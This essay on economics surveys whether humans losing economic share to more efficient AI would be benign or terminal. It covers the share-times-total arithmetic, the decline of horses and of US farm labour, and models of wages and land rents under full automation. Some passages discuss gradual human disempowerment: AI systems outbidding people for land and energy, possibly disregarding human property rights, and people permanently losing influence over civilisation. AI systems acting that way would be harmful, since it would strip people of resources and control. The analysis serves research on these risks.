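# Losing Market Share to More Efficient AI: When It Is Benign and When It Is Terminal

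## Shares, levels and two ways of being outcompeted

Most people live on what they earn by working. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year) for more than a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people might gradually lose influence to artificial intelligence (AI). If AI systems come to do most work more cheaply than people can, that share will probably fall, possibly to almost nothing. People might also own a smaller share of the world's wealth and run a smaller share of its firms.

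A group's share is the fraction it has of some total, such as income, wealth, sales or resources. Its level is the amount it has, measured in goods it can use, regardless of what anyone else has. A group's share can fall while its level rises. For example, a bakery might sell half the bread in a small town and, twenty years later, a fifth of the bread when the town eats four times as much. Its market share has fallen by more than half, but it sells 60% more loaves. Decline is relative when the share falls while the level holds or rises, and absolute when the level falls.

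### Bostrom's two senses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early statement of this distinction in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He asks whether evolution, if left alone, would keep producing things worth having. He imagines uploads, which are software copies of human minds that can duplicate themselves. Some uploads hand more and more of their thinking to specialist modules, until perhaps nobody conscious remains. Others give up everything except work. Both kinds get more done than "eudaemonic agents", Bostrom's term for those that keep their consciousness and their interest in things like humour, love and games.

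The more productive types could outcompete the eudaemonic agents in either of two senses. They might gradually obtain all the resources the eudaemonic agents started with, until the eudaemonic agents die out, which is what usually happens when one organism outcompetes another. Alternatively, the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers as before, and only their shares of the population and wealth would keep shrinking.

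Bostrom doubts that the eudaemonic agents could keep their property for long in the second case, and considers even a secure small share a disaster because of the lost opportunity. Later in the same paper, though, he allows that rivals who reduce the eudaemonic agents' share of resources could be beneficial on balance if they also enlarge the total. He gives the example of robots that own property but feel nothing.

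These two remarks are compatible, because the effect of the rivals' growth depends on where their resources come from. If the rivals take up space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents would otherwise have used, every gain for the rivals is a loss for someone else. But both sides can end up with more if the rivals produce wealth that would not have existed without them and some of it reaches the eudaemonic agents.

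### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction for people and AI. They use "disempowerment" to mean that people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and they describe a milder and a more extreme version.

In relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power while their economic influence shrinks. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, but people still gain from growth because they own capital, or because governments redistribute income or pay everyone a basic income. The economy thrives by the usual statistics, even though more and more of its activity consists of AI systems building computing infrastructure and running calculations for purposes unrelated to people. Kulveit and colleagues accept that quality of life might not drop below today's in this scenario, but they still consider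 losing the ability to direct resources an enormous loss.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Firms might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on because human customers have become too small a part of the market to be worth serving. Trading and planning might become too fast and complicated for people to take part in.

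Kulveit and colleagues apply the same distinction to culture and to the state. Their example of relative decline in culture is that of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools and media have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and spread it further than before, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

Kulveit and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction from Bostrom's, because they count influence as well as resources. Under relative disempowerment, a person could therefore get richer every year while having less and less say in anything. It helps to deal with resources first because the arithmetic is simple.

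### Share times total

The two quantities are linked by one multiplication:

level = share × total

If the share is multiplied by one factor between two dates and the total by another, the level is therefore multiplied by the product of the two. Suppose an economy initially produces 100 units of goods, and people's share of it falls from 60% to 6%. Their share is then a tenth of what it was, so whether they end up with more or fewer goods depends on how much the total has grown.

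| | Total | Human share | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Total grows a hundredfold | 10,000 | 6% | 600 |
| Total grows tenfold | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
| Total grows fivefold | 500 | 6% | 30 |

If the economy grows a hundredfold, people have ten times as much as before. If it grows only fivefold, they have half as much as before.

How fast the share falls also matters. If it takes a century to fall to a tenth, growth of about 2.3% a year, an ordinary rate for a modern economy, is enough to keep the level where it was. If the same fall takes thirty years, the economy has to grow by about 8% a year, and if it takes ten years, by about 26%.

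The share can even approach zero without the level ever falling. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes an economy in which AI systems own capital in their own right and accumulate it alongside humans. The human share gradually vanishes while the stock of human-owned capital keeps growing. This works only as long as the AI systems respect human property rights.

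The formula is true by definition, so it cannot predict which row of the table the world will end up in. It also treats people as a single group. A human level of 600 could mean ten times as much for everybody, or fortunes for a few owners and nothing for those who had only their wages. Some totals, such as the supply of land, hardly grow, so a group whose share of the land halves ends up with about half as much land, however rich the world becomes. This is one reason to worry about AI systems bidding for land and energy.

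### The floor

A decline is terminal when the level falls below the floor and cannot be restored. The floor is the level below which a person, a group or an activity cannot keep going. When people's level halves to 30 units, they are poorer but can still survive if they need 5 units to live, whereas they are dying if they need 40.

Working horses are the usual illustration, and they went through both kinds of decline in turn. Railways took over long-distance haulage in nineteenth-century England, but rail traffic created so much short-distance carting at either end that the number of horses employed in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, according to the essay *Learning more from horse employment history*. The internal combustion engine then arrived and could replace horses at nearly everything, so the earlier growth did not predict what followed. Dimitri, Effland and Conklin (2005),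 in *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*, count 21.6 million work animals on American farms in 1900 and 3 million working horses and mules in 1960, after which the census stopped collecting the figure.

Angry Bear's *Machines Replacing Humans* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who observed that there was always a wage at which the horses could have stayed in work, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed." In a worked example from *Learning more from horse employment history*, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles in a day (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse is less far behind at ploughing, so a farmer who has one of each should let the horse plough an acre. That frees the tractor for a fifth of a day, enough to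 haul another 10 ton-miles. Economists say the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, which means there is always something useful for it to do. But the farmer will keep the horse only if those 10 ton-miles earn more than its upkeep costs.

The cost of upkeep can also change. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep, but farmers went on replacing them. In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that this was because of the other costs of keeping a horse, namely shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's own time, which tractors had not made much cheaper. This is plausible, though nobody in the discussion had firm figures, and it would mean that a fall in the price of one necessity does little for a creature that needs several.

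For the same reason, one has to measure the level in the goods the group needs. If people's money income doubles while rent and food triple in price, they can afford two-thirds as much rent and food as before. An average of all prices could easily hide this. Kulveit and colleagues point out that in an AI-dominated economy, thinking might become very cheap, and with it entertainment in elaborate virtual worlds, while necessities become unaffordable. Such a household might look well off in the official statistics.

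Horses are an imperfect comparison for people in one important way. They owned nothing, so they depended on the value of their work and on their owners' goodwill, which did lead many farmers to keep their old horses after buying a tractor. People can also live on rents, dividends, pensions and public support.

### Farming in the United States since 1900

American agriculture shows how far a share can fall without disaster. Pardey and Alston's *The Drivers of U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth* reports that farming employed 37.9% of the national labour force and produced 15.5% of GDP in 1900. By 2017 the figures were 1.1% and 0.9%. (Dimitri and colleagues put the 1900 workforce share a little higher, at 41%.) Output nevertheless rose to 4.6 times its 1910 level by 2007, with hardly any increase in total inputs. Farming's contribution to GDP grew in real terms even as its share shrank by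 a factor of 15, so by the formula above, the whole economy must have grown more than fifteenfold.

Farm output was 210% higher in 2023 than in 1948, with 76% less labour, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*. Food also became much cheaper in real terms, as Pardey and Alston (2024) note in *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box*, so the gain shows up in goods that everybody needs.

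Farm work itself declined in absolute terms as well as in share. The number of people working on farms fell sixfold during the century, while total private employment in the country quadrupled. But farm employment did not fall to zero. Paid employment in agriculture stabilised in the 2000s and grew by 10% between 2010 and 2024 (USDA Economic Research Service, *Employment in U.S. agriculture grew 10 percent between 2010 and 2024*).

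This was benign for farming families mainly because other employers wanted to hire them. In 1930 about 30% of farmers worked off the farm for part of the year, and by 2002, 93% of farm households had off-farm income. Dimitri and colleagues credit off-farm work with a key role in raising farm household income, which was once below the national average but exceeded it by nearly $8,000 in 2002. In 2024 the median income was $102,748 for farm households and $83,730 for all American households, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Most farmers receive off-farm income; small-scale operators depend on it*.

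The example is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Tractors replaced farm labour, but factories, offices and shops still needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may differ from earlier machines because it could also take over the work that displaced people would otherwise move into.

### What exactly is shrinking

In the farming case, output rose and household incomes did well even as jobs disappeared. Any claim that people are "losing out to AI" therefore needs to be specific about what is shrinking, since it could be any of at least five things: workers' pay, owners' wealth, the number of firms that people run, the activities they value, or their political influence.

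Firms can decline in number while their former owners prosper. The United States had 5.7 million farms in 1900 and 2.0 million in 2017, and many of the families who gave up farming presumably earned more elsewhere. Similarly, people could grow rich by owning shares in companies run entirely by AI systems.

An activity can also continue after it stops being profitable, if somebody pays for it. The median US farm household lost $1,830 on farming in 2024 and earned its living from other sources, mainly off the farm, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Farm Household Well-being* (2026). The department's broad definition of a farm includes many very small ones. Still, many American households evidently keep farming at a loss because they have a salary to cover it. Without that salary, many of them would probably stop farming.

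The total amount of political influence, unlike economic output, cannot grow, so a falling share of it is always a falling level. If the public goes from having the whole say over what a government does to having a tenth of it, economic growth does not make up the difference. But the fall can be slow. Although American farmers became a tiny minority, they kept their votes throughout, and Dimitri and colleagues trace federal support for farm prices and incomes from 1933 through every later reform.

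At the other extreme, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. It counts the loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain that influence, though they might well keep formal authority after losing it.

Pay and wealth can diverge most of all. If AI systems did all the work and people owned all the AI systems, wages might fall to nothing while total human income soared. Someone with a large portfolio would hardly notice the lost salary, but someone with no savings would be in the horse's position, dependent on whatever a day's human work could still earn or on other people's willingness to share.

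## Wages when machines can do all the work

A worker's pay can hold steady while labour's share of national income falls almost to zero. Suppose human work contributes 1 unit of output a year and compute, the computing resources AI systems run on, contributes another 1. Output is 2 units and labour's share is 50%. If compute grows until it contributes 1,000 units, output is 1,001 units and labour's share is 0.1%. People still produce and earn 1 unit.

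This works because the contributions of machines and people add together. At present, machines and people depend on each other. A factory produces very little with hardly anyone to operate it, and extra machines generally make each worker more valuable. Full automation would weaken or remove that dependence.

The economist Philip Trammell points out in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) that almost any economic model implies full automation would greatly increase output and greatly reduce labour's share of it. Total pay is the product of the two, so it could rise or fall. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that wages in a competitive economy are highest at a particular labour share. While labour's share is above that point, further automation raises wages even as it lowers the share.

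### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute. People or computers can do each kind of work. Each unit takes either a fixed amount of a person's time or a fixed amount of compute, which might be small for bookkeeping and large for plumbing. Restrepo also assumes that the world's stock of compute grows without limit and that production has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the quantity of every kind of work doubles output.

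Restrepo then distinguishes between bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy needs ever more bottleneck work to keep growing. If the quantity of this work stayed fixed while output grew, the value of one more unit would rise without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods, science and policing. The quantity of supplementary work can stay fixed without holding up growth or becoming ever more expensive. As examples, he suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges and perhaps academic economists.

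Compute eventually does at least part of the work in every bottleneck. Suppose only people delivered goods. The supply of everything else would grow with compute while the supply of deliveries stayed the same, so deliveries would become more and more expensive. Eventually, their price would justify using any finite amount of compute to provide more of them. People may always do some supplementary work, because its price never rises enough to justify using compute instead.

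Once compute does some of every bottleneck, a person who does a unit of bottleneck work frees the compute that would otherwise have done it. Human work is then equivalent to a quantity of extra compute, and output becomes linear in the two:

output = A × (compute + compute that human work replaces)

Someone who competes with AI systems earns a wage of A times the compute that the person saves, where A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. Any supplementary work left entirely to people adds a further amount of output, which does not grow with compute.

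For example, suppose someone can do a day of bookkeeping, which would take 1 unit of compute, or a day of plumbing, which would take 50. Plumbing saves more compute, so she should be a plumber. If a unit of compute produces goods worth $2, she earns $100 a day. Adding a million units of compute to the economy does not change A, so her pay stays the same.

Trammell argues that, with constant returns to scale, people could still pay $100 for work that a machine could do with a little electricity, because the same electricity could produce many valuable things elsewhere and its price would be high. Restrepo's formula gives the same result when software improves. If the compute needed for every kind of work halves, each unit of compute produces twice as much. The plumber now saves only 25 units, but each is worth $4, so she still earns $100. She earns less if software improves faster at plumbing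 than at other work.

People who do only supplementary work earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, because otherwise firms would use the compute. Their jobs can therefore be stable, but their wages cannot keep growing with the economy.

Labour's share of income could become very small. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ for everyone alive. He puts the total for all the world's computers at 10²¹, with a possible long-run limit of 10⁵⁴. At that limit, human work would earn less than a trillionth of a trillionth of total income.

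Restrepo nevertheless proves that average wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He imagines moving a small fraction of workers, say 1%, into a zone without AGI, where they work as people used to. With constant returns to scale, they would earn there what 1% of workers earned in the old economy. But a competitive economy already maximizes output, so moving these workers cannot increase the total. They must therefore have been adding at least as much outside the zone as they could produce inside it. Competitive firms pay workers what they add to output, so average wages must at least match the old ones, although workers with particular skills can still lose.

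### What comparative advantage guarantees

The no-AGI zone is closely related to the older argument from comparative advantage, which implies that a farmer with a tractor should still let the horse plough. AI systems would presumably outperform people by less at some tasks than at others, so people could also specialise and trade.

*Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Trammell, Forethought, 2026) compares people in an AGI economy to Italians. The rest of the world earns far more in total than Italy, but Italian workers are better paid than they would be if Italy were alone in the world. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once investors have supplied enough equipment for everybody. If the mix is different, existing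 workers gain as a group, although those in occupations where the newcomers are relatively strongest may lose.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee people an occupation of their own. In Restrepo's model, AI systems eventually do some of every essential kind of work, because a trading partner that is much larger than the other ends up producing some of everything important. Its costs then determine the prices. People, as the smaller partner, still gain by choosing their work well.

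Comparative advantage guarantees that people who trade do at least as well as they would by themselves with the same resources, but it does not guarantee them a wage above the cost of living. If food and rent cost $150 a day, the plumber in the example cannot live on her $100, even though she has chosen the best available job and both sides gain from hiring her. Barnett (2025) makes this point in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, in response to people who cite comparative advantage as a reason not to worry.

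Barnett adds that if wages in an economy with only human workers fall below what people need to survive, some workers die, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. When AI systems can fill every vacancy, these deaths no longer make labour scarcer, so wages can fall as low as the cost of running an AI system. He does not conclude that people would starve, because they might have other income.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

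Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, get a much gloomier result from a model that ends in almost the same formula. They break jobs down into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which one could measure by the compute a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity as well as people can, and only people can do the tasks above it. This level rises steadily. Output requires a mix of tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

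Whether machines can eventually do all the work depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. If there is no limit, there will always be some work that machines cannot do. If there is one, perhaps because the brain has finite computing power, machines can do everything from some date onwards. New occupations would not obviously change this, because they may only combine existing tasks. Korinek and Suh give the example of prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of choosing an aim, writing, reading and evaluating the results, all of which people did long before the job existed.

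Wages in the model first rise with automation and then fall. When machines are plentiful, automating another task raises output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also crowds people into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. The gain in output is the larger effect until few human tasks remain, when crowding outweighs it.

Labour stops being scarce when the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the stock of capital (equipment, buildings and computers) and L is the supply of labour. Beyond that point, people also take on tasks that machines do, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They then fall by roughly 85% between about 83% and the threshold,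 where machines still cannot do about 9% of tasks.

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 1 unit of labour, 4.6 units of capital and machines that can do 60.8% of tasks, which gives labour 66% of income. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so one task can only partly replace another. Productivity is 0.5, capital depreciates at 10% a year, and households discount the future at 4% a year, with a risk-aversion parameter of 2. By their formulas, the wage starts at about 1.40 units of output and falls to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds, when labour stops being scarce.

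| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, with unbounded complexity | Rise by roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, followed by an endless supply of harder ones | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

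In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while the wage stays at 0.5. Wages recover in the last scenario because people keep investing, and capital eventually becomes so plentiful that the remaining human tasks are scarce again.

Unbounded complexity is therefore not enough to protect wages, because automation can still outpace investment. With these parameters, long-run wage growth is highest, at 18% a year, when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. If they take over 15% a year, wages grow by only 6% while output grows by 18%, so labour's share of output falls towards zero even though pay keeps rising. If they take over more than 18% a year, wages collapse permanently, even though there are always some tasks that machines cannot do.

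A society might also decide to keep some jobs for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. Korinek and Suh simulate a planner who wants wages to grow as fast as possible and can hold back automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, the planner lets automation run freely for about 14 years and then slows it down, so wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. Society loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had. Restricting AI to protect wages would therefore leave society poorer in the long run than allowing full automation and sharing the proceeds, if sharing were politically possible.

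Trammell disputes the low final wage in these scenarios. He argues that Korinek and Suh have no particular justification for how they extend a description of today's economy to one in which capital fully replaces labour, and that equally reasonable extensions could put the final wage almost anywhere. For instance, full automation could raise wages if a robot takes much more capital to build than the tools that make workers more productive. The simulations are therefore better evidence about the mechanism than about how far wages would fall.

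### Starting from today's economy

Restrepo's result and Korinek and Suh's are compatible because they compare the final wage with different starting points. Restrepo's proof compares an AGI economy with one that has no compute. By that comparison, wages don't fall in Korinek and Suh's model either, since they are 0.5 with no automation and 0.5 with full automation. But the simulations start with a partly automated economy, in which workers earn 1.40 because plentiful capital already does most of the tasks and makes their scarce labor more valuable. Full automation removes that premium, so the wage falls from 1.40 to 0.5.

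Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) respond to Restrepo in *Discussion*. They accept that workers would be better off under complete automation than under no automation, but consider it unclear whether workers would be better off than under today's partial automation. They cite research by David Autor and Thompson, which found that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

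Restrepo's account of the transition suggests that what happens to wages depends on what limits automation. If the software exists but compute is scarce, firms automate each kind of work only when it becomes worth the compute, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but the software is missing, firms automate each kind of work as soon as somebody works out how. Wages can then jump up or down, and once software can do every task that a particular skill is useful for, the pay for that skill drops at once to the value of the compute needed to do the same work. Today's wages include pay for things that no AI system can yet do, however much compute it uses, so at least some workers are exposed to such drops.

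Average wages also hide large differences between workers. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where people vary in skill, a shrinking minority earns ever higher wages while everyone else's pay collapses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a milder example in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In its most extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, but wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster than they otherwise would.

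Thompson and his co-authors also object that compute may never fully replace work in which being human is part of the product, as in professional sport, though they concede that growth could continue without automating such work. They doubt constant returns to scale on the consumers' side, because people whose income doubles do not want twice as much of everything. They spend a larger share of it on things like health care and education, and may eventually have enough of some goods. Finally, they object to Restrepo's assumption that workers receive what they add to output, because the owners of AI firms could become powerful enough to pay them less.

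They also question whether compute will keep growing so quickly. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013, although chips for parallel computing, which AI systems use, kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can make up for slower hardware. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models by as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. A slowdown in compute would mainly postpone Restrepo's final state, leaving workers in the transition for longer.

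Workers can also lose if investors move capital out of the tools people use. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with two sectors, one run entirely by robots and one in which people work with equipment. As robots become more productive, investors get a better return by building more of them, so they put less into equipment for people. Wages then rise only if technology in the human sector improves quickly enough to compensate. If equipment earns a third of the human sector's income, that sector's labour-saving technology has to improve more than half as fast as the robots do. Restrepo's proof does not cover this case, because workers in his model use no equipment. A zone without AGI would need tools, so it would have to offer investors as high a return as the robot sector does.

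### High wages as an incentive to automate

As wages rise, firms can save more by replacing workers with machines. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines able to do all work are possible at a fixed cost, however high, they will eventually become profitable if wages keep rising, even if the machines never improve.

No firm would buy a robot that can do everything a worker does but costs twenty times as much per year. If wages grow by 2% a year and the robot's cost stays the same, however, the two will cost the same after about 150 years. From then on, firms can meet any further demand for labour with robots, and accumulating more capital no longer raises wages. If robots became cheaper, this would happen sooner.

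This argument implies a ceiling on wages but does not by itself imply that they fall. The ceiling can also rise if general technological progress makes each worker and robot more productive. However, the ceiling makes it hard to preserve a high labour share by steering technology towards tools that help workers, because success would increase the reward for inventing machines that replace them.

The incentive to automate highly paid work also makes Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario look less secure. They assume that automation advances at a fixed pace, however much people earn from the tasks that remain. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, considers whether people could keep their wage share by mastering ever more complex tasks, and reluctantly concludes that high pay for those tasks would encourage firms to automate them too. Restrictions on automation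 could also come under pressure. Korinek and Suh note that it might become hard to defend keeping human judges if AI judges were demonstrably fairer.

### The assumption that no essential input is fixed

Restrepo's reassuring result requires that compute and human skill be the only scarce inputs, and he acknowledges that the proof fails otherwise. People in a zone without AGI would have to compete with the AGI economy for other inputs they need, such as land and energy. They might then be unable to produce what people produced before AGI.

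A fixed input also undermines constant returns to scale, because doubling the number of workers and machines on the same land does not double output. Trammell illustrates this with an economy in which people and machines are interchangeable and output is the square root of their combined number. One more worker adds about 0.24 units of output when that number is 4, but only 0.025 when it is 400. If people and machines still complement each other a little, the complementarity can partly or wholly offset the crowding. Trammell regards constant returns as a reasonable approximation for economies not too different from today's.

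The fixed input need not be physical. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, considers an economy that runs short of well-defined problems for AI systems to work on. Restrepo's plumber earns her wage by saving compute, but the saved compute is worth something only if it has another use. If there is more compute than the problems require, some of it sits idle and the price of compute falls to zero. If the AI systems can also work without human help, everyone who knows less than they do becomes unemployed, and the income goes to whoever owns the problems.

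In Garicano's model, compute stays worthless only if it costs too much to turn a vague need into a task that a firm can specify, check and pay for. Suppose an AI system solves 80% of the problems it attempts and a solution is worth $100, so each attempt is worth $80 on average. If preparing a task costs $30, entrepreneurs keep preparing tasks until compute is scarce again and worth $50 per attempt. If preparing a task costs $90, they stop, and compute stays worthless. When every task requires a human contribution, as radiology still did in 2025 because of legal liability and the variety of real cases, people keep their jobs even if compute is free.

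Korinek and Suh find that when production depends on a fixed input such as minerals, labour eventually loses its scarcity even if task complexity is unbounded. Barnett, whose pessimism also rests mainly on fixed inputs, puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century.

Restrepo is more optimistic, partly because he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He also argues that even without that expansion, total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. But that total includes rent, so landowners could gain while people who live only on their wages become poorer.

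## Scarce inputs: when AI outbids people for land and energy

Restrepo's proof about wages fails if production needs a fixed factor, which is an input, such as land, whose supply cannot grow much. Electricity can also behave like a fixed factor over a few years, because power stations and transmission lines take a long time to build. When people and AI systems need the same fixed factor, they have to bid against each other for it. This is the most direct way for people to end up with less in absolute terms, and not just a smaller share.

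### How crowding lowers the wage

Barnett builds his case for falling wages on the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how inputs combine into output. With land included, it is:

Y = A·K^a·N^b·T^c, where a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital, T is land, and N is the number of workers, including AI systems that can do a person's job. The exponents a, b and c are the shares of income that go to capital, workers and land. Doubling all three inputs doubles output, but if c is 5%, doubling only capital and workers raises output by about 93%.

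The competitive wage, which is what one more worker adds to output, is b × Y/N. Writing that out gives:

wage = b × A × (K/N)^a × (T/N)^c

If investors build capital as fast as the number of workers grows, K/N stays constant. Land per worker, T/N, keeps shrinking. In growth rates, therefore:

wage growth = growth of A − c × growth of N

Suppose that land receives 5% of income and that N grows by 30% a year, continuously compounded, so that it doubles every 2.3 years. That would be fast for a workforce, but Barnett points out that the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years. At that rate of growth in N, technology has to improve by 1.5% a year to keep wages from falling. That does not seem especially hard if AI also speeds up research.

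The requirement is much harder to meet if capital grows more slowly than N. Barnett thinks this could happen early on, because AI systems can multiply as fast as factories can make chips, whereas doubling the American railway network would take enormous planning and permitting. If capital receives 35% of income and grows by 10% a year while N grows by 30%, technology has to improve by 8.5% a year. Most of that comes from the shortage of capital, which investment can eventually fix, but the rest comes from land and is permanent.

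### The wage measured in land

The rent on a unit of land is what one more unit would add to output, or c × Y/T. Dividing the wage by the rent gives the amount of land that a worker can afford:

wage / rent = (b/c) × (T/N)

Technology drops out of the formula because better technology raises the wage and the rent in the same proportion. If the number of workers doubles, a day's pay rents half as much land, regardless of how technology changes.

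A worker's pay can therefore rise and collapse at the same time, depending on what she wants to buy. Suppose that technology improves by 3% a year, twice the rate needed to protect wages in the first example. After ten years:

| | Change over ten years |
|---|---|
| Number of workers, human and AI | 20 times as many |
| Wage, measured in average output | Up 16% |
| Rent on land | 23 times as high |
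| Wage, measured in land | Down 95% |

People want land mainly for food and housing, and the same reasoning applies to a single product. For people to keep affording it on their wages, its production technology has to improve each year by at least land's share of its cost multiplied by the growth rate of N. If N grows by 30% a year and land makes up 1% of the cost of a haircut, an improvement of 0.3% a year is enough. If land makes up 20% of the cost of food, farming has to improve by 6% a year, and a product with a 50% land share has to improve by 15%. Products that use a lot of energy would follow the same rule if energy were also in fixed supply. Necessities could therefore become unaffordable even while most other things got cheaper.

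How worrying this is depends largely on c. Trammell considers the force weak at present because natural resources receive a relatively small share of output. The Forethought essay on labour as a luxury puts mining at only 1.2% of American GDP, but adds that natural resources could in principle come to dominate the economy. The Cobb-Douglas formula rules this out because it assumes that land's share is constant. If firms find it hard to economise on land, its share will rise as it becomes scarcer. With a share of 30%, technology in the first example would have to improve by 9% a year instead of 1.5%. If firms can easily substitute other things for land, the share will fall and the problem will fade. Today's small share is therefore reassuring about the near future, but it is weak evidence about an economy with a thousand times as many workers.

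### Barnett's forecast

Barnett puts the odds of wages falling below subsistence at one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. His estimates draw on a precedent from the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, when arable land was scarce, technology improved slowly, and growing populations pushed wages down towards subsistence. Wages rose above that level only when innovation began to outpace population growth. Barnett thinks AGI could at first push wages higher still by accelerating innovation, and that wages might hold up for many years after firms deploy it widely.

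Barnett does not expect this to last, because technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once productivity (A) stops growing, only the negative term in the formula remains, and wages fall for as long as N rises. They stop falling only when they reach the cost of running an AI system. If an AI system needs a tenth of the land and energy that a person needs to do the same work, wages would fall to a tenth of what a person needs to stay alive. Barnett expects AI systems to need less land and energy than people for the same work, since people get tired and distracted and did not evolve for modern jobs. He imagines computer hardware taking over so much land that a person could no longer earn enough to eat.

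This argument supports the direction of the change much better than its timing. Barnett believes that technology is still far from its physical limits, and a calculation about 30,000 years does not show that wages will collapse within a hundred. AI could help technology reach those limits sooner, since growth of 10% a year would improve it nearly 14,000-fold in a century, but wages would presumably do well in the meantime. The 20-year figure seems to depend more on capital falling behind than on land running out. Barnett also allows for regulations that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to let AI systems govern or manage.

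Trammell agrees that wages reliably fall if resources are scarce enough and machines are close enough substitutes for people. In the comments on Trammell's essay, Barnett replies that these are almost exactly his own conditions, and that he finds them fairly plausible. They therefore disagree mostly about how likely the conditions are.

### More land, more energy or a share of the rent

One reply to Barnett is that people do not need a fixed amount of land. If farmers grow twice as much on each acre, a family needs half as much land for its food. But for products that use a lot of land, output per acre has to keep up with the growth in AI workers. Yields also have biological limits, unless food production moves away from ordinary crops.

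The supply itself could also grow. Data centres do not need fertile soil, so they could stand in deserts, at sea or eventually in orbit, and AI might help to build much cheaper sources of energy. If the supply of land and energy grows, the formula becomes:

wage growth = growth of A − c × (growth of N − growth of T)

If T grows as fast as N, the squeeze disappears. This might well happen for a while with energy.

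Expansion into space would postpone the problem for longer. But since nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space within reach can grow no faster than the cube of time, which means at most 3% a year after a century of expansion and 0.3% a year after a thousand years. A workforce that doubled every few years would soon outgrow it. AI workers also need energy, so growth in their numbers would eventually have to slow. How people fare depends on how much land and energy per worker is left when that happens.

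People who own land have a more dependable protection. Someone with an acre can always live on it or rent it out, however many AI systems are bidding for land. In the ten-year example, the rent she collects rises 23-fold while her tenant's wage rises by 16%. Barnett has since developed his point about other income with the co-founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that wages will plummet while living standards rise sharply.

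### What happened to the horses

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had fallen by nearly nine-tenths by 1960. The number of horses elsewhere fell sooner, from 3.45 million in 1910 to about 380,000 by 1925.

Horses and mules also lost nearly all the land that had fed them. A farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. In 1915, feeding horses and mules took 93 million acres of cropland, and in the decades around that year they ate more than a quarter of the national harvest. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres. Farmers used the rest to grow food and fibre for people, and gave most of the horses' pasture to cattle.

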